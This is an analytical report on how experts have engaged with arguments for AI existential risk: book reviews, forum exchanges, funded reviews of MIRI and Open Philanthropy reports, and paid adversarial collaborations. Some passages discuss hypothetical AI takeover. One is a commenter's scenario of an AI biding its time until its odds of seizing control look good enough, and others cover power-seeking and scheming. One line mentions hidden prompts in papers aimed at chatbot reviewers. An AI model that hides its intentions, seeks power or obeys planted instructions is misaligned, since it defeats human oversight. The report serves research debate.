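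Their last major objection was to the idea that humanity gets only one try. They wrote that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but can't take over the world, and that AI systems will pass through a similar middle stage, when people can find and fix problems, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They concluded that the book's method was closer to theology than to science.

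### What forum readers said back

A reader copied Barnett and colleagues' essay to the Effective Altruism Forum on January 27, 2026, two months after it first appeared. One of the first objections was that the authors were wrong to insist on empirical evidence. Another reader said that the most dangerous behavior might not appear until AI systems are very capable, so logical argument may be all anyone has before then. This reader added that when researchers produce such behavior in a laboratory, critics dismiss the experiment as contrived.

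This objection is partly right. If a theory predicts that weak AI systems will mostly behave well, their good behavior doesn't refute it. But Barnett and colleagues reasonably asked for a theory that makes some testable prediction about earlier systems, not for proof from an existing superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares also weaken their defense by citing the misbehavior of current AI when it supports them. Collier called their thesis "selectively permeable to evidence" for this reason.

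One reader gave a more technical reply to the evolution argument, pointing out that developers can adjust every connection in a network, but only through a simple scoring rule and a standard update procedure, both of which would easily fit into DNA. In practice, the reader wrote, developers "define some loss functions on vibes and see what works". A loss function is the score that developers train a network to minimize. This is a good answer to the claim of precise control, because developers can be able to change every connection without knowing what to change it to, but it doesn't establish that the resulting goals will be deadly.

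A reader who was fairly convinced by the case for AI risk wished the essay had addressed the strongest version of that case. This reader considered alien goals a distraction, since a superintelligent human with selfish goals would be dangerous too. The reader had discussed the book with friends, who each found flaws in it and then ways to repair the argument. Another participant, who admired the essay, objected that the repaired argument was no longer Yudkowsky and Soares's and that they would almost certainly reject it.

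Both had a point. Barnett and colleagues set out to answer a whole community, and refuting one book can't do that. But it is a lot to ask critics to improve an argument before refuting it, especially when its defenders can't agree on which parts are essential. These two readers could not settle whether alien goals were central to the case, even though the book devotes a chapter to them.

Much of the discussion of Barnett and colleagues' essay was about money. One reader found the arguments reasonable but could not read them in good faith, because the authors' business was speeding AI up. Another answered that MIRI pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and that both would probably lose their jobs if they announced that the risk was low. A third replied that such salaries are ordinary in the AI industry, whereas Barnett would probably become a billionaire if Mechanize succeeded.

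Barnett said that he had been criticizing arguments for AI risk since at least 2023, before he had any plan to start an AI company, and that keeping quiet would have protected his interests more easily. He thought social groups influence people's opinions much more than money does. A reader replied that this defended him against a charge of lying, but that motivated reasoning is mostly self-deception. Yudkowsky said that a donor had once given him cryptocurrency partly so that he could afford to change his mind.

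The admirer of the essay regretted that only one comment so far had addressed its substance, while a long argument had developed about salaries. A commercial interest is a reason to check claims carefully, but it does not affect whether the objections about evolution and evidence are sound. A university researcher considering a similar essay would see that even a reply some readers thought strong had mainly prompted discussion of its authors' motives.

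### Two computer scientists respond

Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who had corrected LeCun about Hinton and Bengio, responded to the book because he received a draft and an invitation to comment. He offered "preliminary thoughts", which he said weren't a review, in a blog post also called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). He doubted that an AI's goals are independent of its abilities in the way the book's argument requires. He also suspected that practical bottlenecks would slow the self-replicating machines in its takeover story. He still recommended the book to everyone and wanted governments to be more cautious.

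Aaronson recalled that around 2008 he and most of his computer science colleagues considered Yudkowsky's worries "comically premature". In the comments, he said that he used to ask at the time "what exactly do you want me to do about it?" and still thinks the question was fair. An academic in 2008 had little reason to speak up against the argument, and would have had no obvious next step after accepting it.

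The other response came from Boaz Barak, who teaches a course on AI safety at Harvard and was working on the subject at OpenAI. In *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Barak (2025) posted his quick impressions on LessWrong because he would not have time to write the full review he had hoped to. He praised the book's honesty and agreed that AI would not be safe by default. He mainly disagreed with the sharp line Yudkowsky and Soares draw between AI before and after it can kill everyone. He expected abilities and failures to grow continuously, giving people many chances to learn from the failures, although he thought humanity was "perfectly capable of blowing all its shots".

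Defenders of the book replied that gradual growth doesn't remove the problem. People can learn from a failure only if they survive it, so at some point safety methods must work where nobody has been able to test them. In the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to making a coworker the pretend dictator of a town to find out whether he would abuse real power over a country.

One commenter described how gradual progress could lead to a sudden change in behavior. In the example, an AI's estimate of its chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and it acts only when the estimate reaches 23%. It appears safe for 22 days and then tries to seize control. If its developers could trick it into overestimating its chances by five points, it would act on day 18, when its real chance was 18%. If the attempt failed, they could then study it.

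Barak answered that there would be many copies of many AI systems, so some would give themselves away. With invented numbers, if each of 300 copies had an independent 1% chance of acting too early and being caught, the chance of catching at least one would be:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%

But copies of the same model may well make the same calculation and wait to act until the same day, in which case 300 copies give little more warning than one. So the disagreement depends partly on whether different AI systems would make different mistakes, which researchers can study now.

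Barak also asked what evidence from current AI would change his opponents' expectations. One opponent named two results that would, which were near-zero failures on safety tests within a model's abilities and a complete explanation of the inner workings of GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards. Neither would probably change this person's overall view, but both would be some evidence against it. This at least partly answers the charge that nothing could ever count against the theory.

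The exchange was courteous and much more detailed than LeCun's on Twitter. It was also a lot of work for Barak, who had no time for a review. He wrote more than a dozen replies, including one about as long as his original post, which he wrote because there were too many comments to answer individually. According to his blog, he once introduced another LessWrong post "with the hope I am not overstaying my welcome", so even a Harvard computer scientist who works on AI safety could feel like a guest there.

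Neither man is a typical skeptical expert. Barak studied deceptive AI at OpenAI, and Aaronson had done safety research there and was about to debate Soares at a conference for the community's bloggers. Both already knew the arguments and some of the people, so responding was easier for them than it would be for most of their colleagues.

### The shifting target

Informed readers disagreed about whether the book was the right text to answer. Aaronson called it "far and away the clearest, most accessible presentation" of Yudkowsky's beliefs. The Effective Altruism Forum post *I enjoyed most of IABIED* recommended its first two parts as the best explanation for a general audience, although its author thought crucial counterarguments had gone unanswered. Collier found the book less coherent than Yudkowsky's earlier work and advised newcomers to look for "the real argument" in his blog posts from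 nearly 20 years ago. The LessWrong post *jdp reviews IABIED* recommended other old papers and articles by Yudkowsky and complained that "almost nobody has read it besides me". A commenter agreed and was surprised by how many professional alignment researchers had not read them.

One of the readers who wanted a stronger version of the argument pointed to an older book, *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed it for the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2015, according to his list of *Book and Article Reviews*. An academic who answered the case for AI risk then would have had to deal with a new version of it ten years later.

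The book's critics and authors sometimes disagree about what it assumes. Collier thought its conclusions required a "fast takeoff", the kind of sudden jump LeCun had called impossible, and complained that Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend the idea. In response to a draft of her review, Yudkowsky said his arguments don't require a fast takeoff. Collier still thinks they do, because with slower progress people would get more than one try. A critic could therefore spend a month refuting fast takeoff and then hear from Yudkowsky that the book's argument doesn't depend on it.

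Collier also weakens the claim that the theory is unfalsifiable. She recalls that Yudkowsky once predicted AI would spend almost no time between the abilities of a village idiot and those of Einstein, and says it has spent plenty of time there. So the theory, or an early version of it, made a prediction that failed. Nobody has settled how much that failure should count against the conclusion. "Unfalsifiable" is too strong, but critics are right to object when a failed prediction does not reduce confidence in the conclusion.

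Part of the confusion comes from treating MIRI as the voice of the whole AI safety community. Scott Alexander wrote in his Astral Codex Ten *Book Review* that most people in AI safety, including him, are uncertain and confused. Collier reports that most safety researchers have important disagreements with MIRI. Many expect several competing AI systems to become dangerous over a period of years, giving people chances to intervene. Refuting Yudkowsky doesn't refute these researchers, but no equally famous book presents their views to skeptics.

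### What an outsider has to get through

The vocabulary is an obstacle even for people who comment regularly. Under Aaronson's post, a reader argued against the "orthogonality thesis", the claim that an AI can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal. The reader pointed out that an AI making paperclips and an AI curing disease would both need factories and scientific research. Aaronson replied that this was a good description of instrumental convergence, another central belief of the people worried about AI, but no objection to orthogonality.

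Critics also misstate the arguments in more serious ways. Barnett and colleagues wrote that the theory most naturally predicts that we should catch today's AI systems plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares expect nearly the opposite, since an AI that can't yet win has little reason to try. Defenders make mistakes too. One told Barak that he had misread the book's comparison of AI development to climbing a ladder that explodes at an unknown height, but conceded when Barak quoted the page.

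LessWrong's reputation also discourages academics. Transformer reports that the site hosts posts on transhumanism and "techno-eugenics" alongside technical work, and that members have endorsed unsupported claims about how AI systems will reason. Krueger told the forum that such claims lead some established researchers to place its members at the peak of "mount stupid", when beginners know very little but feel very sure. Researchers with that impression have a reason to ignore the forum's good posts too.

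Comparisons with religion have a similar effect. Saphra compared the book to religious recruitment, and Barnett and colleagues compared it to theology. In *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, Marcus noted that the New York Times had likened it to Scientology, but he advised readers neither to panic nor to dismiss the book. The comparison doesn't show whether the book's premises are true, but a scientist who accepts it will see little need to reply.

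The separation also hurts the AI risk community. Transformer describes complaints from language-processing researchers that newcomers from AI safety ignore the main academic venues and "reinvent" existing methods. It also quotes researchers who compared studies of scheming AI to the ape-language research of 50 years ago, in which enthusiastic scientists read too much into animals' behavior. These critics warned that a small, close-knit set of authors had written most of the claims about scheming. Outside reviewers are well placed to notice when researchers read too much into an AI's behavior.

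However, peer review is a weaker remedy than it seems. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which in this field is "like three years in the rest of the world". Reviewing is unpaid, and many academics now leave it to ChatGPT. The practice is common enough that ICML, a leading machine learning conference, has condemned it. ICML has also banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers that tell chatbots to review them favorably. Well-informed people responded to Barak's post with detailed objections that a conference might never have produced.

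### Which barriers could come down

Some of these difficulties come with any specialized subject. Terms such as "instrumental convergence" each replace a sentence of explanation, and newcomers to any research field are expected to learn its terms. People also find it easier to work with friends. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a small team, told Transformer that he has to vet strangers but not people he already knows, and people hiring for a university laboratory could say the same. The community also can't produce one agreed argument while its members disagree.

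MIRI and its rivals could make it easier to see where they disagree by each publishing a short statement of their case that identifies its essential premises and the evidence that would weaken them. For example, Yudkowsky could have stated in one line, before Collier wrote her review, whether his argument needs a fast takeoff. MIRI's online supplement answers many objections at length, but it gives critics more to read without identifying which parts of the argument are essential.

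Researchers' reluctance to publish for a machine learning audience is also largely a choice. One reason Krueger heard was that they didn't know how to write such papers, which a co-author could fix. Another was that they already worked with everyone worth talking to, which is itself the problem. They could post a paper in the usual academic format immediately, as most machine learning researchers do, and go through the slower conference review later. A skeptical professor could then read and criticize the argument without first joining a forum.

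Skeptics who claim to refute the case for AI risk should also say whose case they mean and check that the people who made it would recognize the summary. Barnett and colleagues named and quoted the book, but they were less careful to describe what its theory predicts for today's AI in a way its authors would recognize. That gave defenders an easy reason to set aside the better objections in the reply.

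## Experts paid to review AI risk arguments

The people who answered *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had to decide on their own that a reply was worth the effort, and then deal with readers' responses. A funder can remove much of this burden by choosing the text, asking an expert what is wrong with it and paying for the answer. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned outside reviews several times from 2016 onward and published many of them.

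### Why an expert might accept

Commissioning a review addresses several of the reasons experts stay silent. The fee pays for their time, and a professor whose colleagues tease them for reading about rogue AI can say, "I was asked." The funder sets a question within the expert's field, and the work ends when the expert submits the review, whereas anyone who posts on a forum may face comments for weeks. The funder can also keep the expert's name private.

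An example with invented numbers shows how these terms combine. Suppose a review takes 40 hours and the expert values each hour at $150. A signed review carries a 10% chance of a hostile episode that the expert would pay $20,000 to avoid. Anonymity cuts that chance to 1%. The expert values contributing to the debate at $1,000.

cost of a signed review = 40 × $150 + 10% × $20,000 = $8,000

cost of an anonymous review = 40 × $150 + 1% × $20,000 = $6,200

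| Offer | Benefit to the expert | Cost to the expert | Accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1,000 | $8,000 | No |
| $6,000 fee | $7,000 | $8,000 | No |
| Anonymity | $1,000 | $6,200 | No |
| $6,000 fee and anonymity | $7,000 | $6,200 | Yes |

The expert would refuse a fee that only covered their hours, because they count the remaining risk as a $2,000 loss and value contributing at only $1,000. Anonymity lowers the smallest fee they would accept from about $7,000 to about $5,200. Someone who valued the review at $10,000 because it might help prevent a catastrophe would write it unpaid and sign it. A commission therefore matters most to experts who place little value on contributing.

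This argument is unproven, since no reviewer seems to have said publicly that a fee or a promise of anonymity persuaded them to take part. The evidence for it is indirect. For example, a $50 offer raised the response rate in the AI Impacts pilot, and an invitation prompted Aaronson's comments on Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

### The reviews of MIRI's papers

In 2016 Open Philanthropy was deciding how much money to give MIRI, whose work it found unusually hard to judge. Most of that work was mathematics about how an ideal reasoner should think, for example how to assign probabilities to statements it has no time to prove. Few academics studied these questions.

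MIRI put forward five recent papers and results. Open Philanthropy asked four technical advisers, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, to study them, and commissioned outside reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. It withheld the names of all eight outside reviewers and published their reviews of three papers. It did not say what it paid the reviewers or how many of them worked in machine learning.

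Open Philanthropy's account of the grant suggests why a reviewer might have wanted anonymity. Open Philanthropy, a major funder, believed that how MIRI communicated had made many mainstream AI researchers dismissive of the problem, or reluctant to work on it "for fear of being associated with MIRI and its ideas". However, it gave no examples and was describing other people's motives.

The outside reviewers did not have to take a position on AI risk. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) reproduces an e-mail in which Nick Beckstead, the grant's lead investigator, described their task. They would judge whether the arguments were reasonable, how new the results were, how hard they were to get, and whether they improved understanding of reasoning. Beckstead left it to the four advisers to judge whether the work reduced AI risk. A professor who thought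 the whole worry absurd could therefore accept the job, so the reviews are not evidence of whether any of the eight held that view.

The reviewers also answered a set list of questions, which appears in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). One was how hard it would be for somebody else to get similar results. The suggested unit for the answer was months of a graduate student's work, which professors routinely estimate.

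Most of the reviews were lukewarm. One outside reviewer called MIRI's researchers "smart guys" with "no real computer science sensibilities", but admitted to only glancing at some of the papers behind that impression. Another reported gaps in a paper's main proof and said that nobody could prove the result as written. A second reviewer of the same paper thought it added very little to existing knowledge. A paper on making a theorem-proving program reason about its own proofs was the exception. Its one outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately.

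Soares, who was already running MIRI, had predicted how the reviews would go. He gave the theorem-proving paper only a 10% chance of a "good" verdict from outsiders, but it received the best one. He also wrote that he would be "quite surprised" if anybody called the result in the other paper incorrect. MIRI responded to the reported gaps by publishing clarifications of the proof. Soares wrote that he agreed with "pretty much all" of the review that found little new in that paper, and MIRI (2016) publicly called the criticisms reasonable in general. Few exchanges on Twitter or the forums went so smoothly, perhaps because the reviewers weren't trying to impress an audience and didn't have to keep replying.

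Open Philanthropy's advisers compared the combined output under review to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. In light of the reviews, the funder gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years that it had considered. It justified part of the grant as compensation for the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review process.

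A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, mainly because a machine learning researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding had reviewed MIRI's "logical induction" result very positively. The eight earlier outside reviewers, who were generally lukewarm, had not assessed that result because MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential in 2016.

There is a better reason to be careful about that review. The researcher was interested in AI safety, and Open Philanthropy said it had previously found nobody with similar credentials who was as excited about MIRI's work. A funder that keeps asking will eventually find an enthusiast. If each qualified reader had a 10% chance of loving the work, the chance of finding at least one such reader among ten would be:

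1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

Open Philanthropy did not report how many people it had asked, so outsiders can't tell how much weight the one review deserved. The funder remained skeptical of MIRI's research on balance, and said only that there was now a much stronger case that the research had some chance of being extremely valuable.

### The reviews of the timelines reports

Open Philanthropy next commissioned reviews of its own research. Its staff had written several long reports on when "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, might arrive. In September 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then the funder's co-chief executive, used them to estimate that the chance of it arriving was more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. Karnofsky described in *AI Timelines* which reports outsiders had reviewed. In *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky’s AI timelines*, Simon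 and Vasco looked up who most of the reviewers were.

| Subject of the report | Outside review |
|---|---|
| How much computing power it would take to match a human brain's abilities ("Bio Anchors") | Seven reviewers, four of them in computer science departments or AI companies and one anonymous |
| What the history of failed attempts implies about the date of AGI | Three reviews by two philosophers, an economist and a computer scientist |
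| Whether AI could cause explosive economic growth | Several reviewers, of whom five read the final version, including three academic economists |
| How much computing the human brain does | More than 20 conversations with experts, but no published reviews |
| Long-run economic growth, and past AI forecasts | None |

Machine learning researchers were a minority of the experts involved. Karnofsky defended this by arguing that people who build AI have only part of the expertise needed to forecast it, much as solar and oil companies have only part of the expertise needed to forecast climate change.

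Joe Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell, reviewed the second report, by Open Philanthropy's Tom Davidson. Davidson treated every year since 1956 as a trial in which researchers could have created AGI but didn't. From this he estimated a roughly 7% chance that they would succeed by 2036. Halpern called it the most serious attempt at such an estimate he had seen, but wouldn't bet money on it. He objected mainly to using a single probability when nobody knows which one is right, and preferred to keep several and choose the action with the least potential for regret.

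Davidson replied with an invented decision about whether to invest in AI safety. The numbers are payoffs.

| | AGI is near | AGI is far away |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 3 | 0 |
| Don't invest | 1 | 1 |

Suppose that there are five equally plausible theories, and only one of them implies that AGI is near. The average payoff from investing is then:

(1 × 3 + 4 × 0) ÷ 5 = 0.6

Not investing always yields 1, so the usual method of maximizing the average favors not investing. Halpern's approach compares regrets instead. Someone who invests when AGI is far away gets 1 less than the better choice would have yielded, while someone who fails to invest when AGI is near gets 2 less, so investing avoids the larger regret. Halpern's criticism sounded skeptical and was a reason to distrust the forecast, but in this example it favors doing more about AI risk, which a one-line summary of his review as "critical"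 would leave out.

The growth report, which discussed whether AI could raise world economic growth to 30% a year by 2100, drew more direct disagreement. In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, the economist Jones thought this very unlikely. Davidson had argued that growth had already risen tenfold, from about 0.3% to 3% a year, so it might do so again. Jones pointed out that the ratio depends heavily on how slow growth used to be. If growth was once 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make 300% growth plausible.

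Jones also argued that economies depend on whatever they are worst at producing. American farming has become so productive that food is cheap, which is why farming now accounts for only a couple of percent of the economy. People spend most of their money on things that are still hard to provide. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them wouldn't get passengers anywhere faster.

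Davidson conceded that he should rely less on the tenfold comparison, but replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same objections to dismiss 3% growth. He added that AI able to do expert work could supply much more medicine, teaching and advice without new infrastructure. The exchange didn't settle the disagreement, but it showed that the answer depends on how much of the economy AI can take over before something else becomes the bottleneck. Jones, who studies economic growth, didn't have to discuss rogue AI to take part.

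Karnofsky concluded that the case for taking transformative AI seriously still held, and said he believed it "more strongly than before". He acknowledged significant disagreements with some reviewers, but said that none of these seemed to show that a report contradicted a clear expert consensus. He also wrote that no field of experts on these questions existed, so a report could hardly have contradicted such a consensus.

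A forum critic later complained that many of the reviewers had disagreed strongly with the reports. By the critic's count, all three reviews of the second report were strongly negative, and so were two of the three reviews on growth by academic economists. One of those economists put the probability of explosive growth at "Like 0% low". Davidson answered that he had responded to every review, and that most of the quoted criticisms of the second report were about its precision, not whether its estimate was too high. He was right about the criticisms of the second report, but the economists did think his growth estimate was too high.

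### Twelve reviews of one argument

The commission closest to the main dispute concerned a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" Carlsmith divided the argument into six steps, each assuming the ones before it. By 2070, people will be able to build AI systems that plan and understand the world well enough to gain power. They will have strong incentives to build them. Making such systems safe will be much harder than making unsafe ones that look attractive. Some of the unsafe systems will seek power in very harmful ways. They will permanently disempower humanity, and that will be an existential catastrophe. His probabilities gave:

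0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 5%

Open Philanthropy published twelve reviews. A thirteenth reviewer, an academic economist, declined to make theirs public. The instructions in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* allowed short answers and let reviewers send comments privately if they didn't want Carlsmith to see them. Neither the published list nor the instructions mention a fee.

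At most three of the twelve reviewers worked in machine learning or a neighboring field. One was Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks. The other two, a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist, were the only reviewers who stayed anonymous. They put the overall risk at 2% and less than 0.001%, both lower than Carlsmith's figure. This is consistent with anonymity helping skeptical experts take part, but two people are far too few to show that it does, and neither gave a reason for withholding their name.

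The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest estimate, 0.00002%, and Soares gave the highest, more than 77%. The median was about 3%, but the mean was about 17%, mostly because of high estimates from Soares and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 project. The table shows where some of the reviewers disagreed.

| Reviewer | Capable AI by 2070 | Incentives to build it | Hard to make safe | Very harmful failures | Permanent loss of power | Catastrophe | Overall |
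|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith (author) | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| David Wallace, philosopher | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | not given | 2% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The engineer and Wallace both estimated 2%, but for almost opposite reasons. Wallace thought sufficiently capable AI was unlikely to exist by 2070. The engineer was almost sure it would, but expected people to notice and correct problems before they became serious. Thorstad also expected capable AI, but doubted nearly everything that was supposed to follow from it. In a public debate, all three would have been on the skeptical side, and the audience would not have seen how little they agreed on.

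AI's progress since 2021 has badly weakened the objections based on when capable AI would arrive, but it has done much less to refute the engineer's or Thorstad's. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) gave capable AI only a 25% chance of arriving by 2070. Three years later, he became known for an essay arguing that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2027.

The fixed questions may also have affected the answers. Multiplying six probabilities tends to give a small result, and a reviewer who is slightly too doubtful at each step ends up far too doubtful overall. Ben Garfinkel, whose answers implied a risk of 0.4%, later said he was surprised by how small the number was and would have guessed a couple of percent. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to about 44%, but he gave 65% as his overall estimate. He and Soares warned about this weakness in the method.

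Carlsmith published responses beside many of the comments. About a year after the report, he raised his estimate from 5% to more than 10%, although most reviewers had given figures below 5%. He may still have taken their comments into account, since a reviewer can improve an argument without changing its author's conclusion.

Thorstad kept writing about the subject after his paid review, in which he had asked for a stronger argument that AI systems would tend to seek power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), published five years after Carlsmith's report, he examined the leading defenses of that claim and argued that none establishes it in a strong enough form. Thorstad also writes a blog criticizing effective altruism, so he would probably have spoken up without an invitation. But Carlsmith's report gave him a precise version of the argument to criticize, something Barnett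 and his co-founders at Mechanize later said they couldn't find.

### Fees and prizes

A member of the Effective Altruism Forum proposed making such commissions routine by paying experts, preferably from outside effective altruism, to spend a few hours or days writing a point-by-point response to a particular article. The author had often been frustrated that critics of AI risk didn't address the arguments that seemed most important. At a public talk, an audience member can ask only one short question, and a badly phrased one gets a useless answer. The author compared the proposal to paying someone to write an article or attend a workshop, and thought that prestige, as well as money, might attract academics.

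Readers suggested hiring professional statisticians and philosophy students, publishing every review within a month, and interviewing experts on a podcast after giving them an article to read. One reader pointed out that Gates had already done similar interviews with AI researchers. Another doubted that anyone could tell after only a month which articles deserved the expense.

Prizes are easier to organize, because the funder doesn't have to choose the experts. But they pay only the winners, and only after everyone has done the work. In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran the AI Worldviews Contest for essays that might change its views on AI timelines and risk. Open Philanthropy received 135 submissions, and six winners shared $225,000. The average payment per entry was:

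$225,000 ÷ 135 = $1,667

The expert in the earlier example, who needs more than $7,000 to write a signed review, would not enter. With an average prize of $37,500, that expert would need an almost 19% chance of winning, more than four times the average entrant's chance. Entries also had to be new published work, so entrants took on any reputational risk before knowing whether they would win any money. A contest therefore attracts people who would enjoy writing the essay anyway or who are confident that the judges will like it, and busy skeptics are unlikely to be in either group.

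Judges' tastes add to the uncertainty. Open Philanthropy said that it could easily imagine another panel choosing different winners, and that some essays won for arguing clearly for conclusions the judges rejected. Critics sometimes win, as when a separate contest for criticism of effective altruism awarded a prize to a critical review of Bio Anchors.

The forum critic of the timelines reviews also objected to an earlier contest announced by the Future Fund, a grantmaker that has since closed. The critic argued that experts would be more willing to enter if they knew of a case in which a critical review had changed the funder's mind, or at least knew why previous reviews had not. Doubts about whether a review will have any effect matter for commissions too. The expert in the example accepts an anonymous $6,000 commission by a margin of only $800. They would refuse it if they came to believe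 that nobody would act on the review and valued contributing at $100 instead of $1,000.

### The funder's choice of critics

The most serious weakness of these commissions is that the funder chooses the reviewers. Of the five people who reviewed the final version of the growth report, the two who found little to disagree with both had ties to forecasting or effective altruism. One later worked for the Future Fund, and the other, Ege Erdil, later co-founded Mechanize. The three academic economists were all more doubtful. In a group that small, replacing one economist with another forecaster would have made the report look much better supported.

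The median estimate in the reviews of Carlsmith's report also depends on which reviewers are included. It is 2% without the three highest of the twelve estimates and 9% without the three lowest. Simon and Vasco judged the timelines reviewers credible based on their positions, but did not analyze their reviews. The reviewers' credibility doesn't show whether other credible people would have said something different.

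The funder may choose the evidence as well. In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked for a selection of MIRI's work that favored newer staff, because it wanted to know what additional employees would contribute. A defender of MIRI complained that the selection left out the one paper written for academic readers. Soares had given that paper at least a 40% chance of a good verdict from outsiders, a higher chance than he gave any of the papers the outsiders reviewed.

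Payment also invites titotal's suspicion that critics will side with whoever pays them. The reviews are fairly strong evidence against crude bias, since reviewers told Open Philanthropy that its grantee's proofs had gaps and that its staff's forecasts were implausible. A fixed fee helps because the reviewer earns the same for any verdict, though someone hoping for another commission may still soften the wording. Anonymity makes experts more willing to speak but less convincing, because readers can't check an unnamed reviewer's connections to the funder.

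The funder also decides what to do with a bad review, and Thorstad has since asked how it would respond to one. MIRI received much less money after the 2016 reviews, while Karnofsky came away from the timelines reviews more confident. It may be easier to act on criticism of somebody else's work. People who were more worried about AI risk than Open Philanthropy have also objected to its reports. In the discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, one participant agreed that the funder's views around 2020 amounted to a median of about 30 years until transformative AI and a 10% chance of ruin, but denied that it had published the reports to promote those views.

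Finally, hardly anyone seems to read commissioned reviews. Open Philanthropy published many of them as online documents that readers could reach only through a footnote or a list of links. One forum member thanked the critic of the timelines reviews for summarizing "expert reviews that I didn't know existed". Commissioned reviews can therefore improve a funder's private decisions while leaving the public debate as one-sided as before. Experts are more likely to reach the public when a university invites them to comment, or when a paid exchange publishes both sides' answers together.

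### The dispute over "Democratising Risk"

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp wrote "Democratising Risk", a paper criticizing the methods of existential risk research, without a commission. They were early-career researchers in the field who shared some of its ideals, so they were not the kind of skeptics this report mostly covers. But when the paper came out in late 2021, Cremer described in unusual detail the difficulties that writing it had caused them.

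Carla Zoe Cremer called "Democratising Risk", her 2021 paper with Luke Kemp, "the most emotionally draining paper we have ever written". They had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over whether to publish it and how funders would react. More than 20 people reviewed the paper, about half of them chosen because they were likely to disagree, and Cremer and Kemp published the 28th version. Some reviewers helped improve it, while others accused the pair of bad intentions. Cremer wrote that the best predictor of a hostile reaction was how strongly the reviewer identified with effective altruism.

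According to Cremer, some people tried to stop publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Senior scholars privately told her and Kemp that criticizing central figures in the movement could end a researcher's chances of funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. "We don't know if these concerns are warranted," she added. Other members of the community thanked them in private but did not want their names connected with the arguments. Cremer and Kemp had also considered publishing anonymously, but decided against it because they wanted a community in which nobody needed to.

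William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, replied that it pained him to hear this. He offered to fund detailed criticism of the movement's ideas and asked readers to suggest people to write it. Several forum members praised his response. Another reader was less sure that the authors had been mistreated, since the people who criticized the paper had been asked to do so, but agreed that any opposition to writing it at all was a problem.

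Cremer's account is good evidence that people were afraid and that the authors lost working relationships. It is much weaker evidence that funders punish critics, because neither she nor the scholars who warned her named anyone who had lost a grant. By then, Open Philanthropy had published harsh reviews of its own reports. However, a young researcher whose whole field depends on a few donors needs their goodwill in a way that a tenured economist reviewing one report does not. Fear could keep such researchers quiet even if every donor tolerated criticism.

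A commission would have solved only some of Cremer and Kemp's problems. It would have paid for their time and made it harder for colleagues to argue that they shouldn't write the paper. But if Open Philanthropy had paid, they would have been working for the funder whose reaction their colleagues feared, and if they had softened a sentence, readers would have wondered why. Cremer asked the movement to fund critical work and to find more varied sources of money. An outside body that gives no grants in the field would be a more credible sponsor, but if it doesn't think AI risk is important, it has little reason to pay for a critique.

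## Paying both sides to argue: the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict important events, paid people on both sides of the AI risk dispute to discuss it for eight weeks. The project was an adversarial collaboration, a structured exchange in which opponents learn to state each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the results. Open Philanthropy funded the work.

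The institute had run a tournament in 2022 in which experts and superforecasters exchanged arguments about threats to humanity. Superforecasters are generalists with a measured record of accurate predictions, mostly about world events a year or two ahead. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never seen the arguments for AI risk before and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions.

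### Eight weeks of paid argument

Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 skeptics from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and had explained their reasoning well. They also recruited 11 worried people whom they expected to put the risk above 10%. Open Philanthropy's staff suggested the first worried participants, and the team then looked for others among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

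The institute asked participants to work three to ten hours a week and paid them by the hour for up to ten. The skeptics first read Karnofsky's series of essays on why this could be the most important century in history, along with other material that Open Philanthropy's staff recommended. Most of them also attended three question sessions with AI risk experts. Rosenberg and colleagues don't describe a similar list of skeptical reading for the worried group.

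Most of the discussion took place on a private forum, where moderators stepped in when it turned combative. Every two weeks each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which the two summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes.

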